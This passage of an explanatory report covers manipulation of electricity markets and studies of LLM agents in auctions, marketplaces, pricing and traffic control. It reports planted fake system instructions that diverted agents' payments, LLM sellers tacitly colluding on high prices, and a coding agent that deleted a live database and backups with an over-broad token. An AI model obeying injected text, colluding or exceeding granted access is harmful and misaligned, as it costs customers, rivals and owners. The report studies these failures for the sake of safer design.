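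JPMorgan kept finding other gaps. FERC investigated 12 strategies, and JPMorgan started ten of them while an investigation was under way. In one, it bid −$30 per MWh for the last hours of the day, and the software scheduled a plant to run at high output. JPMorgan then bid $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. the next day. A plant can reduce its output only gradually, so the software had to keep buying from it during those hours, when the market price was about $12.

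In another case, JPMorgan told MISO that a Michigan plant with a minimum running time of four hours had to run for 20 hours. The plan would have earned about $2.5 million in make-whole payments for $123,000 worth of gas, but a MISO operator intervened manually. A scheduling program has to stay within a plant's physical limits, and a seller can exploit this by misreporting those limits or by raising its price when the plant cannot stop.

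In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. The evidence about its bids and payments is therefore strong, but no court tested FERC's finding that the firm intended to deceive the operators.

The operator could have detected Strategy A sooner from its own payment records. On 22 September 2010, the make-whole payment to one plant was more than twice its market revenue. An automatic review of every plant with such a pattern might have caught the problem within weeks. Honest owners would also face some paperwork, since an operator sometimes needs a plant for local reliability when prices are too low to cover the plant's costs.

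A stronger check would limit the guarantee to costs that the owner can prove. Owners would then have no reason to seek out make-whole payments, but an honest owner could lose money if the accepted costs omitted a real expense, such as wear from frequent starts. Better electricity meters would not have helped, because the plants did produce the energy at minimum output.

### American Efficient and other people's savings

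PJM uses its capacity market to pay plants for promising to be available. From 2009, its rules also allowed sellers to offer energy efficiency in that market. For example, a company that installed LED lighting in a factory could sell the expected reduction in demand, because the grid would need less generating capacity. The seller had to own the reduction or control it by contract.

American Efficient, a company in North Carolina, bought sales records from retailers, calculated how much electricity the products should save, and sold those savings to PJM. In one example FERC describes, the company paid Home Depot 15 cents for the record of a $10,619 refrigerator sale. The buyer had no contract with American Efficient, which did not tell buyers it was claiming their savings. The company made similar claims for more than a billion items. Some had been sold before it had any agreement with the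 seller, and in some years those items accounted for about a third of the capacity it sold in one market.

In April 2026, FERC (2026) ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) puts the total capacity sold to PJM over more than ten years at 20,750 MW. That total is the sum of yearly commitments that averaged about 1,900 MW, roughly the capacity of two nuclear reactors.

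The refrigerators and light bulbs may well have saved electricity, but FERC objected that people would have bought them anyway and that PJM's payments therefore produced no additional savings. The company also received $26.9 million for "overperformance" during Winter Storm Elliott. PJM funds these bonuses from penalties on plants that fall short of their commitments, and FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that the money should have gone to generators that had exceeded theirs.

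American Efficient denies breaking the law or misleading anyone. It told Utility Dive that PJM had reviewed and approved its participation more than 30 times in ten years, based on detailed submissions. It also argued that its agreements with retailers gave it the right to sell the savings.

FERC found that the company's submissions had left out important facts, including how little it paid retailers. The company also did not tell PJM that the grid operators in New England and the Midwest had expelled it from their markets. A former policy director testified that the company's leaders had worried that disclosing this would "poke the bear". The company called her a "disgruntled employee", according to INDY Week. Even if PJM approved the company 30 times, the approvals are weak evidence of the savings if PJM relied on the company's own account of them.

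A federal district court may still review FERC's order. If a company does not pay a penalty within 60 days, FERC must sue in that court, which reviews the facts and the law afresh. Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order* reported that American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026, and that FERC's public records showed no such lawsuit as of 22 July. The company is pursuing a separate lawsuit over whether FERC's process violates its right to a jury trial. In November 2025, the judge in that case refused to halt FERC's proceeding.

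On 11 August, PJM asked the bankruptcy court to put an independent trustee in charge of American Efficient, according to Stretto's *American Efficient* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 26 August. When PJM asked for the trustee, no court had ruled on whether the company had committed fraud.

The bankruptcy also shows that a large penalty can be hard to collect. American Efficient listed assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion. FERC held the parent company and other affiliates liable too, but PJM may never recover most of the money it paid.

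A shared list of sellers that any grid operator had expelled would have been the easiest early check. New England's operator set out its objections in a letter in August 2019, and MISO expelled the company in 2021. Such a list would place almost no burden on honest sellers, although a seller expelled by mistake from one market could have trouble in every other.

PJM could also have asked a sample of buyers whether they had agreed to let anyone sell their savings. Requiring a contract with every buyer would be much more expensive. American Efficient received about $508 million from PJM and MISO for more than a billion items, or at most about 50 cents per item. Collecting a signature for each light bulb could easily cost more than that, so a contract requirement might also end honest schemes that discount efficient bulbs.

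It is harder to prove that a scheme changed what people bought. A meter can record how much electricity a household uses, but not how much it would have used with a different refrigerator. An honest seller might have to compare sales in shops with and without the discount, which would be expensive for a small scheme.

FERC has since approved the removal of all energy efficiency resources from PJM's capacity market after the 2025/2026 delivery year, according to JD Supra's *FERC Proposes Landmark Penalty for Alleged Energy Efficiency Resource Capacity Market Manipulation*. The removal prevents false claims of this kind, but honest sellers also lose their payments. Affirmed Energy, an affiliate of American Efficient, challenged the change and lost in a federal appeals court in February 2026. In July, it asked for more time to take the case to the Supreme Court (*Application for Extension of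 Time to File Petition*, 2026).

### Ketchup Caddy and the customers who never signed up

Ketchup Caddy, originally a company for selling a car accessory, began selling MISO promises in 2019 that large electricity users would cut their demand in an emergency. FERC found in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) that the company had registered these customers without their knowledge. One of its two owners, a programmer, had spent about a year building a tool to collect customer data from the website of the Illinois utility Ameren. The other owner chose customers from the data and registered them with MISO.

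MISO did make some checks, such as rejecting customers that another seller had already registered. It also required evidence that each customer could reduce its demand, but it accepted a "mock test" instead of a real one. The owners looked for times when a customer's electricity use happened to fall, then submitted graphs of those drops as evidence. Ketchup Caddy sold 211 MW in the 2019 auction, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021. FERC describes the mock-test rule as applying only before the 2020/21 planning year, so whatever replaced it did not stop the scheme.

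An anonymous tip to MISO's hotline exposed the scheme, and MISO removed the company in October 2021. By then, Ketchup Caddy had collected about $1 million. Other sellers had lost much more, because the fictitious capacity lowered the auction price for everyone. MISO's market monitor reran the three auctions without Ketchup Caddy's offers, and FERC's staff used the results to estimate the other sellers' lost revenue at $17.6 million, or about $17 for every dollar Ketchup Caddy received.

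FERC fined the company $25 million and the owner who had registered the customers $1.5 million. It also ordered him to return his half of the payments; the programmer had already returned the other half in a settlement. The evidence is stronger than in the American Efficient case because that owner admitted in testimony that he knew the customers would not reduce their demand if MISO called on them, and he did not contest FERC's findings. American Efficient had contracts with retailers and still disputes what rights those contracts gave it.

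A few phone calls to the registered customers would probably have exposed Ketchup Caddy. If a fraction f of a seller's customers have not agreed to take part, the chance that n random calls reach at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

None of Ketchup Caddy's customers had agreed, so a single call would have been enough to show this. If only one customer in ten had not agreed, 30 calls would find at least one of them 96% of the time. MISO would need to get the phone numbers from the utility, because a dishonest seller could supply a friend's number. The calls would take little of an honest seller's time.

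Other checks would cost honest sellers more. A real test can require a factory to stop its machines for hours. A larger deposit would put more of a dishonest seller's money at risk, but could also keep out small companies. Ketchup Caddy provided a bank guarantee of about $229,000, less than a quarter of what it collected and just over 1% of the losses it caused.

MISO has also sought tougher penalties for customers and sellers who do not reduce demand when called on, and FERC approved them in October 2026 (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*). Two commissioners urged the parties to watch whether the penalties drive reliable participants out of the market. Penalties also work slowly against a seller like Ketchup Caddy, since its customers' failure to respond may not become apparent until MISO needs them to cut demand.

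### False measurements

Grid operators also rely on measurements from power plants, lines and substations. They check these readings against one another, because the power entering any part of the grid must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. This check is good at catching a single faulty meter, but it can miss several false readings that are consistent with one another.

In the earlier example, a city needs 300 MW. The operator schedules only 200 MW from distant plant A, in case one of its two 200 MW lines fails, and 100 MW from local plant B. Suppose B produces only 40 MW and A automatically makes up the difference. The table shows the true values and two sets of false readings, in megawatts.

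| Meter | True value | One false reading | Coordinated false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 260 | 260 | 200 |
| Line 1 | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| Line 2 | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| Plant B | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| City | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Do the readings agree? | Yes | No, 260 + 100 is not 300 | Yes |

With the coordinated readings, the operator sees a safe grid and pays B for 60 MW that B did not produce. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry 260 MW, 60 MW over its limit. A selfish plant owner could want these false readings for the money, and an adversarial participant could want them to hide the danger.

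The check fails because it tests only whether the readings fit a possible state of the grid, and false readings can fit one too. Someone who can alter enough meters and knows how the grid is connected can choose false readings that add up. Accidental errors can also pass the check. For example, if a software fault makes every meter read 5% low, the totals still balance. A small false reading can pass as ordinary measurement error.

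Protected meters make coordinated false readings harder to produce. A protected meter might have a sealed case, sign its readings digitally and send them over a separate link. If the operator protects only A's meter in the example, an attacker can still report that B is producing 100 MW and the city is using 360 MW, and the readings will agree. But if the operator protects both A's meter and the city's, it knows that A is supplying 260 MW of the city's 300 MW, so B must be producing 40 MW.

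This small grid has two independent unknowns, the outputs of A and B, so the operator needs two protected meters that together determine both. Protecting the meters on both lines would not be enough, because both reveal only A's output. A real grid has many more unknowns, and protecting enough meters to determine them all could be expensive. The operator also still needs to inspect the meters for faulty wiring or calibration, because a digital signature proves only which meter sent a reading.

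Other participants can also help. The false readings would deprive A's owner of payment for 60 MW, so it has a reason to keep its own records and could complain as soon as it saw the bill. The people whose savings American Efficient sold had no such bill to check.

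## How do LLM agents behave under formal protocols?

A reservation protocol keeps cars apart only if their driver agents follow it, and a second-price auction gets honest bids only if bidders recognise that honest bidding is in their interest. An LLM agent may misread the rules, or follow them and still choose badly.

Agents from different companies increasingly exchange messages through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another, hand over tasks and negotiate. These standards govern how messages travel, but they don't make negotiation efficient or hard to manipulate. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) added formal negotiation rules to A2A messages and measured how close LLM agents came to the best possible results.

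### Bargaining with and without a protocol

In the main task, two agents divide two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, the first agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second agent has the opposite values. Neither agent can see the other's values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they score 400 points together, the maximum. An even split of both goods looks fair but scores only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

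The agents negotiated under three conditions. In the first, they chatted freely. In the second, they had to send structured offers that stated the turn number and each side's share of each good. In the third, a program also checked every message before delivery. It returned any message that broke a firm rule, such as an offer after the deadline, and flagged odd ones, such as an offer worse for its sender than the last.

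Albayaydh and Zhao used two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Llama 4 Scout from 2025. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 30 times per condition.

| Model | Condition | Negotiations that reached a deal | Average share of the best score, if they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free chat | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
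| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free chat | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

With structured messages, both models succeeded in 100% of negotiations, but their success rates in free chat were already high. An earlier run recorded only 70% for the smaller model in free chat because the software that read the transcripts missed some agreements. After a repair, the software still missed two real deals, one because the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the numbers. The true gain was therefore one or two negotiations in 30, which could be chance. The clearer benefit of structured messages is that a program can determine whether a deal exists and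 what its terms are.

The deals were mediocre. The smaller model did little better than an even split under any condition, while structure helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades. Checking made the smaller model's results much more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for Llama 4 Scout, but its spread fell only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance with 30 trials.

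In another task, three agents had to agree on exactly how to divide five jobs. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts. A programming error gave the agents the same strict instructions in every condition, so the results don't show whether structure would have helped.

### Why a sound auction can get bad bids

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed second-price auction among three agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the agent that valued it most won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always 90, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

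The auction is strategy-proof, but the agent still has to work out or guess that bidding its true value is best. The checking program was running, but it could not detect a dishonest bid. It can confirm that a bid arrived on time and that the bidder did not change it later, but it has no access to the bidder's true value, so it accepts a bid of 75 as valid whether that value is 75 or 90.

These errors cost nothing in the experiment, because the agent would have won at the same price with any bid above 65. They would be expensive against a closer rival. Suppose the rival honestly bids 80 and the agent bids 75 instead of 90. The rival wins and pays 75, so the agent's owner misses a gain of 10 and the seller receives 5 less than in an honest auction. If the rival instead honestly bids 95 and the agent bids 100, the agent wins and its owner pays 95 for something worth 90. The rival misses a gain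 of 5, and the seller receives 5 more. The owner might never find out about either loss. A monitor that checked only whether the right bidder won would have given both Llama models a perfect score.

The highest value was 90 in all 30 auctions, so they repeat a single case. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of five models in seven kinds of auction, usually with three copies of a model bidding against one another. The table shows the average distance between bids and the theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published experiments.

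| Bidder | Second-price | First-price | First-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.7% | 24.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 38.2% | 53.7% |

GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. It did much worse in the auction shown in the last column, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of that value. The winner of such an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most, so a sensible bidder bids well below its estimate.

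An LLM agent can also state the right strategy without following the procedure. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the steps, so it recorded no bids.

In auctions where the bidders' values were related, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with sealed bids and 0.8% with an open clock. Even describing a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out improved bidding by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Protocol designers can therefore choose a format based on how easily agents can follow it, as well as on whether it rewards honesty.

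### Shopping in ordinary language

In an auction, an agent has little to read besides the rules. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question them in ordinary language, receive priced offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each purchase was scored as its value to the customer minus its price, and it had value only if it included every item and amenity on the customer's list.

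When the search returned only the three best matches, customers' total gain came close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Longer lists of ordinary search results made the agents choose worse. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model strongly favored the first offer to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third offer. In effect, they followed a "first come, first served" rule that nobody had chosen for the market. This rule rewards sellers for answering quickly, even if a slower seller has a better price.

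Bansal and colleagues also included dishonest sellers that invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller, harming both customers and honest rivals. The protocol defined five kinds of action, but a description containing a false award was still valid under it.

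Qwen3-14B was a faulty participant, in the sense used for cars and power plants. Even without deception, it sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Strategy-proofness protects against lying by one participant, but not against collusion among several. In the earlier auction among cars that valued a slot at 30, 20 and 10 cents, the winner paid 20 cents. If the second car had not bid, the winner would have paid 10 cents, and the two could have shared the saving.

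LLM sellers can reach a similar result without any agreement. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize profit over either a long or a short period. The baseline is the competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

| Sellers | Price above the baseline |
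|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The patient agents' written reasoning emphasized avoiding a price war. Adding enough sellers broke the pattern of high prices, and so did giving the agents different goals. Mixing a larger model with a smaller one did not, so a market with several different models could still have high prices. Results with GPT-5-mini were broadly similar. Explicitly telling agents to avoid collusion changed how they set prices.

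Other experiments had similar results. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices settled 12% to 32% above the Nash equilibrium level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Fish and colleagues, who found that small changes in a prompt could substantially affect how far prices rose.

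Power markets are prone to this problem because a few sellers meet every day. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated repeated auctions in which households or firms sell electricity to one another. At first, LLM agents traded more than a simple learning program did, because they needed no period of trial and error. But when every bidder used an LLM, sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, and their share of the gains was still growing when the simulation ended.

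High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a plant behind a congested line can charge more without colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, therefore applied three further tests to four simulated generators. They checked whether rivals punished a generator that cut its price, whether prices fell when the agents had little memory and ignored future rewards, and whether a price-cutter gained at first but lost later. Only some of the high-profit outcomes were consistent with collusion. The bidders were reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, so the results may not carry over to LLMs, though the same tests would apply to them.

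In this simulated market, the operator's dispatch calculation kept the flow on every power line within its limit whatever the generators bid, so collusion could make customers overpay but could not overload the modelled grid.

### Intersections and air traffic

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) puts an LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in charge of a simulated four-way intersection. For each approach road, the model chooses one of three instructions: go, give way, or share the crossing with another busy road at reduced speed. An ordinary program converts the instruction into speeds for the cars. The model takes about 1.6 seconds to answer, so the system queries it while cars are still far away and stores the answers for reuse in similar situations. In medium traffic, the system called the model about 19 times an hour and took 98.8% of its decisions from storage.

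The average delay in medium traffic was 22 seconds, compared with 87 for a reservation system and 204 for fixed-cycle lights. In heavy traffic the gap was smaller, with an average delay of 262 seconds compared with 287 for the reservation system. That reservation system may have been a weak baseline. It delayed cars by 15 seconds on average even in light traffic, whereas Dresner and Stone's delayed them by well under a second, though in a different simulator.

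Lakas and colleagues measured delay, queues, fuel use and how well the system served each car's stated needs, but they did not report the number of collisions. Their safety program slows a car to 2 metres per second once it shares a tile with another car on a conflicting path. By then, the safety invariant has already failed, whereas Dresner and Stone's manager checks the tiles before it lets a car in. If the model takes more than 30 seconds to answer, the system tells cars on every nearby approach road to go, which is nearly the opposite of a fail-safe default. No query timed out in the tests. The simulated cars also declared their priorities honestly, so the results don't show what a car could gain by falsely claiming to be an ambulance.

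*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests six models against road users that hide their intentions. At an unmarked junction, the model has to infer from the other car's speed and braking whether that car will insist on going first or is willing to give way. In harder versions, the other car brakes gently as a bluff and then drives on. Across 200 runs of each of three scenarios, the best model succeeded 68% of the time on average. A short set of handwritten rules, under which the car approaches slowly and waits until the other car commits itself, did much better. The simulated car carried out the model's choices unchecked, except that garbled answers were replaced with a cautious default.

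Several other projects have cars negotiate in language, but instruct them to cooperate. *CoLMDriver* (2025) prompts each vehicle to seek safety and efficiency for all the vehicles, and *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMs to decide the order in which cars cross. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), one agent bargains over road space for all automated vehicles and another for all human drivers. The two agents have opposing interests, but neither steers a car, so the experiment cannot show whether hard bargaining would cause a crash.

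In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained Qwen-Math-7B to keep 20 to 30 simulated drones apart over a Texas city. At each step, the model outputs a command for a drone to accelerate, hold its speed or slow down, and the flight controller carries it out. Training the model to imitate a rule-based program, using data from more than 38,000 of the program's decisions, sharply reduced near mid-air collisions compared with the original model. Further training with reinforcement learning improved coordination but made the model less reliable around drones that followed other policies. The drones differed in speed and sensor range, but none was hostile.

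| Study | What the model chooses | What the simulator measures | Selfish, faulty or hostile participants | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakas and colleagues | One of three instructions per road | Delay, queues, fuel | None | None for conflicts; a program slows cars that already share a tile |
| Kumar | Proceed, yield or stop, and how hard to accelerate | Success, collisions | Bluffing cars and pedestrians | Only for garbled answers |
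| Sharifi and colleagues | Accelerate, hold or slow down | Near mid-air collisions | None | None |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (not LLMs) | Price bids | Prices, profits | Four selfish sellers | Dispatch calculation that respects line limits |

### What these simulators are good for

Roads, airspace and grids make attractive testbeds because a program can score an agent's behavior without reading its explanation, for example by checking whether two cars occupied the same space at the same time. They also have known baselines, such as "first come, first served" or a traffic light, although a comparison is only as good as the version of the baseline it uses.

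Kumar counts a scenario as a valid test only if a handwritten expert beats every fixed policy, such as always stopping. This keeps a model from passing by luck. Kumar first tried to make the scenarios harder by adding random noise to the other car's movements, but the models could average it out over several turns. The models had much more difficulty when the other car hid its intention until late or bluffed.

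Air traffic research also offers a stronger check than the ones in these LLM experiments. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a program that simulates every aircraft's plan forward in time. It flags any pair of aircraft that would come too close, including pairs that would come too close only if the controller lost radio contact with every aircraft. Researchers could place such a program between an LLM and the aircraft, then count how often it intervened.

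The main weakness of physical simulators as a testbed is their narrow range of actions. An agent that can only speed up, hold or slow down cannot invent an award, reveal its owner's budget or persuade a rival to keep prices high. The deceptions in Magentic Marketplace relied on free text, which most of the physical simulators leave out. Good performance in an intersection simulator is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a marketplace.

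Researchers could narrow this gap by adding a free-text field to reservation requests. A simulated car could then claim an emergency or insert instructions for an LLM manager, and researchers could still use the tiles to count exactly how many slots were wrongly granted. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing in an economy sealed off from the real one. A simulated intersection is a small example of such an economy.

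Any such test would need to be repeated for each new model. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and average error in the second-price auctions alone ranged from 55% for Llama 3 8B to 0.2% for GPT-5-mini. Better models may still have weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted dishonest sellers best, but in some of the tests it accepted the first offer every time.

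## Can an AI agent economy have a fail-safe default?

A car that receives no confirmation stays out of the intersection, even if its driver agent is badly written. A similar safeguard could help with LLM agents, because their competence varies so much between models. But doing nothing by default protects people only if there is a state known to be harmless, the system can reach it before the harm happens, and something reveals the fault.

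| Task | Harmless state | Reaching it in time | Noticing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | Nothing booked, or the whole trip booked | Easy before the agent pays; afterwards it depends on the cancellation terms | A missing hotel is easy to spot, but a wrong date may go unnoticed until departure |
| Changing a shared database | The last correct version | Easy while the change is a draft, or if a separate backup exists | A deleted table is obvious, but an outdated value can look normal |
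| Sending a payment | The money stays in the account | Easy until the bank sends it; afterwards the recipient may have to agree to return it | A wrong amount appears on the statement, but a payment to a fraudster looks like any other |

Even these states can sometimes be harmful. Leaving money in the account is fine when the agent is shopping but not when the rent is due that day.

A default can also take effect too late. In April 2026, an AI coding agent was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which it guessed held only test data. A single command to the cloud provider, Railway, wiped the live database and its recent backups in nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent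 Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

Other faults are not immediately visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that planted faults in the messages between agents. Across 29,000 runs, 21% of the failures produced no immediate signal.

### Guarantees that software can copy

Software can enforce a rule of no action without a grant, because a database can reject any command that arrives without a valid one, whereas an intersection manager cannot physically stop a car. This works only if the check applies on every route to the database. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the company's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The PocketOS agent instead used an older interface that deleted volumes immediately.

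Two agents can interfere with each other even if they never change the same thing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example on a cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software, while agent B had to make a test copy of one service. A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B copied the service before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but B's copy still ran the faulty version.

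Exclusive write grants would not have prevented this, because the agents wrote to different places. It happened because each acted on outdated information. Databases traditionally prevent this by locking whatever a program reads or writes until the program finishes. An ordinary program finishes in milliseconds, but an LLM agent may run for minutes while others wait. Agents can also deadlock, each waiting for something the other has locked. In ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, Lyu and colleagues counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial with locks, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have one after another. Without coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials ended correctly.

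Lyu and colleagues' system lets agents work at the same time and tells each one when another changes something it has read. The agent then decides whether its plan still holds. The system was 1.4 times as fast as having agents work in turn, and nearly as accurate. However, it relies on the agents' judgment, and they misjudged a notice in about 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for repairing software, but it is too high for protecting a safety invariant.

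An intersection reservation covers a few seconds and then expires by itself. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, had found a long-lived token (a digital key) on a developer's machine, and Railway (2026) says the token covered the whole account. The agent could not have deleted the live database with a token that expired after ten minutes and covered only the test data.

Expiry also releases resources held by an agent that crashes. If an airline holds a seat for 15 minutes and the agent never returns, someone else can then buy the seat. The airline must check whether the hold has expired when the payment arrives, because a stalled agent may resume and try to use it too late.

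A grant should also work only once. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restarted agent may repeat an action or revive a permission it has already used. A car that gets no reply can safely resend its request, but an agent that retries a payment may pay twice. If each grant has its own number, the bank can recognise the second attempt and ignore it.

Refusing new grants after an incident worked in the simulated crashes because the existing reservations soon ran out. A coordinator that stops issuing tokens achieves little if the old ones remain valid for a year, so this guarantee depends on tokens expiring soon or on the database's ability to cancel them at once.

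### Two agents and one budget

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a simple example of a failure that neither of two agents can see. The agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each sees only its own spending, so each considers its purchase affordable. If both buy, they spend $105,000, a failure that database researchers call write skew.

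A fixed split of the budget would prevent the overspending but rule out one of the purchases in advance. For example, with $50,000 each, B could never buy anything, even if A had no use for its share.

Sterling instead has the agents send proposals to a coordinator, which is the only part of the system that can change the shared records. Suppose A's proposal arrives first:

| Proposal | Already committed | Total if approved | Decision |
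|---|---|---|---|
| A, $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 | Approve |
| B, $60,000 | $45,000 | $105,000 | Refuse |

If B's proposal arrives first, the coordinator approves it and refuses A's. Either way, the total stays within $100,000, and the coordinator logs each decision with its reason. Working out what to buy may be difficult, but the coordinator does not need an LLM to check a proposal against the limit, because the check takes one addition.

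Sterling proves that if the records satisfy the invariants at the start, they always will, even if the agents hallucinate or an attacker controls them. The proof does not show that the invariants are the right ones. A $100,000 limit does not stop A from spending $45,000 on something worthless, or determine which purchase matters more. The guarantee also covers only spending that goes through the coordinator, so an agent with its own credit card could still exceed the budget.

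### When stopping is not harmless

An agent that stops halfway through booking a trip may leave its owner with a flight but nowhere to stay. Designers have three main ways to deal with this.

With staged commitment, the agent prepares its actions but does not release them until the checks are complete. In *Cordon* (2026), the system can roll back local changes, but it must hold effects that others can see, such as messages, until it decides to commit. In *MemTX* (2026), an agent cannot issue a refund while its belief that the customer qualifies is provisional. The agent must first commit that belief to its memory, and the system checks for conflicts with what other agents have written. This catches some hasty actions, but a false belief that passes the checks can still lead to a wrong refund.

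With delayed execution, the system accepts a command but leaves time to cancel it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the older interface. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours, and it would suit urgent payments poorly.

The third method is to undo earlier steps with compensating actions. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Some systems ask an LLM to choose the compensating action, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that the model may invent one or supply the wrong details. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by requiring each tool to register a way to reverse a change before making it, so an ordinary program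 can undo the change.

### What an agent cannot undo

A compensating action does not always restore what was there before. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: the system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

An email fails the third requirement as soon as someone reads it. The agent can send a correction, but the reader still knows what the first message said. A completed payment usually fails the second requirement, because the agent cannot take the money back on its own. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible, and proposes that software mark such actions clearly instead of offering a misleading undo button.

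Undoing an action can also cause new harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. A program that merged the versions kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but it also deleted a row someone had added later.

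Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. Their classifier puts any action it does not recognise in the highest class, which is a sensible fail-safe default. But the counts are rough. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI's help and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the original class, and most of the others were higher.

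### The case for three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can make an LLM agent safe, because the information needed for different checks becomes available at different times. Aviation also uses layers, but mainly so that one layer can catch errors that another misses.

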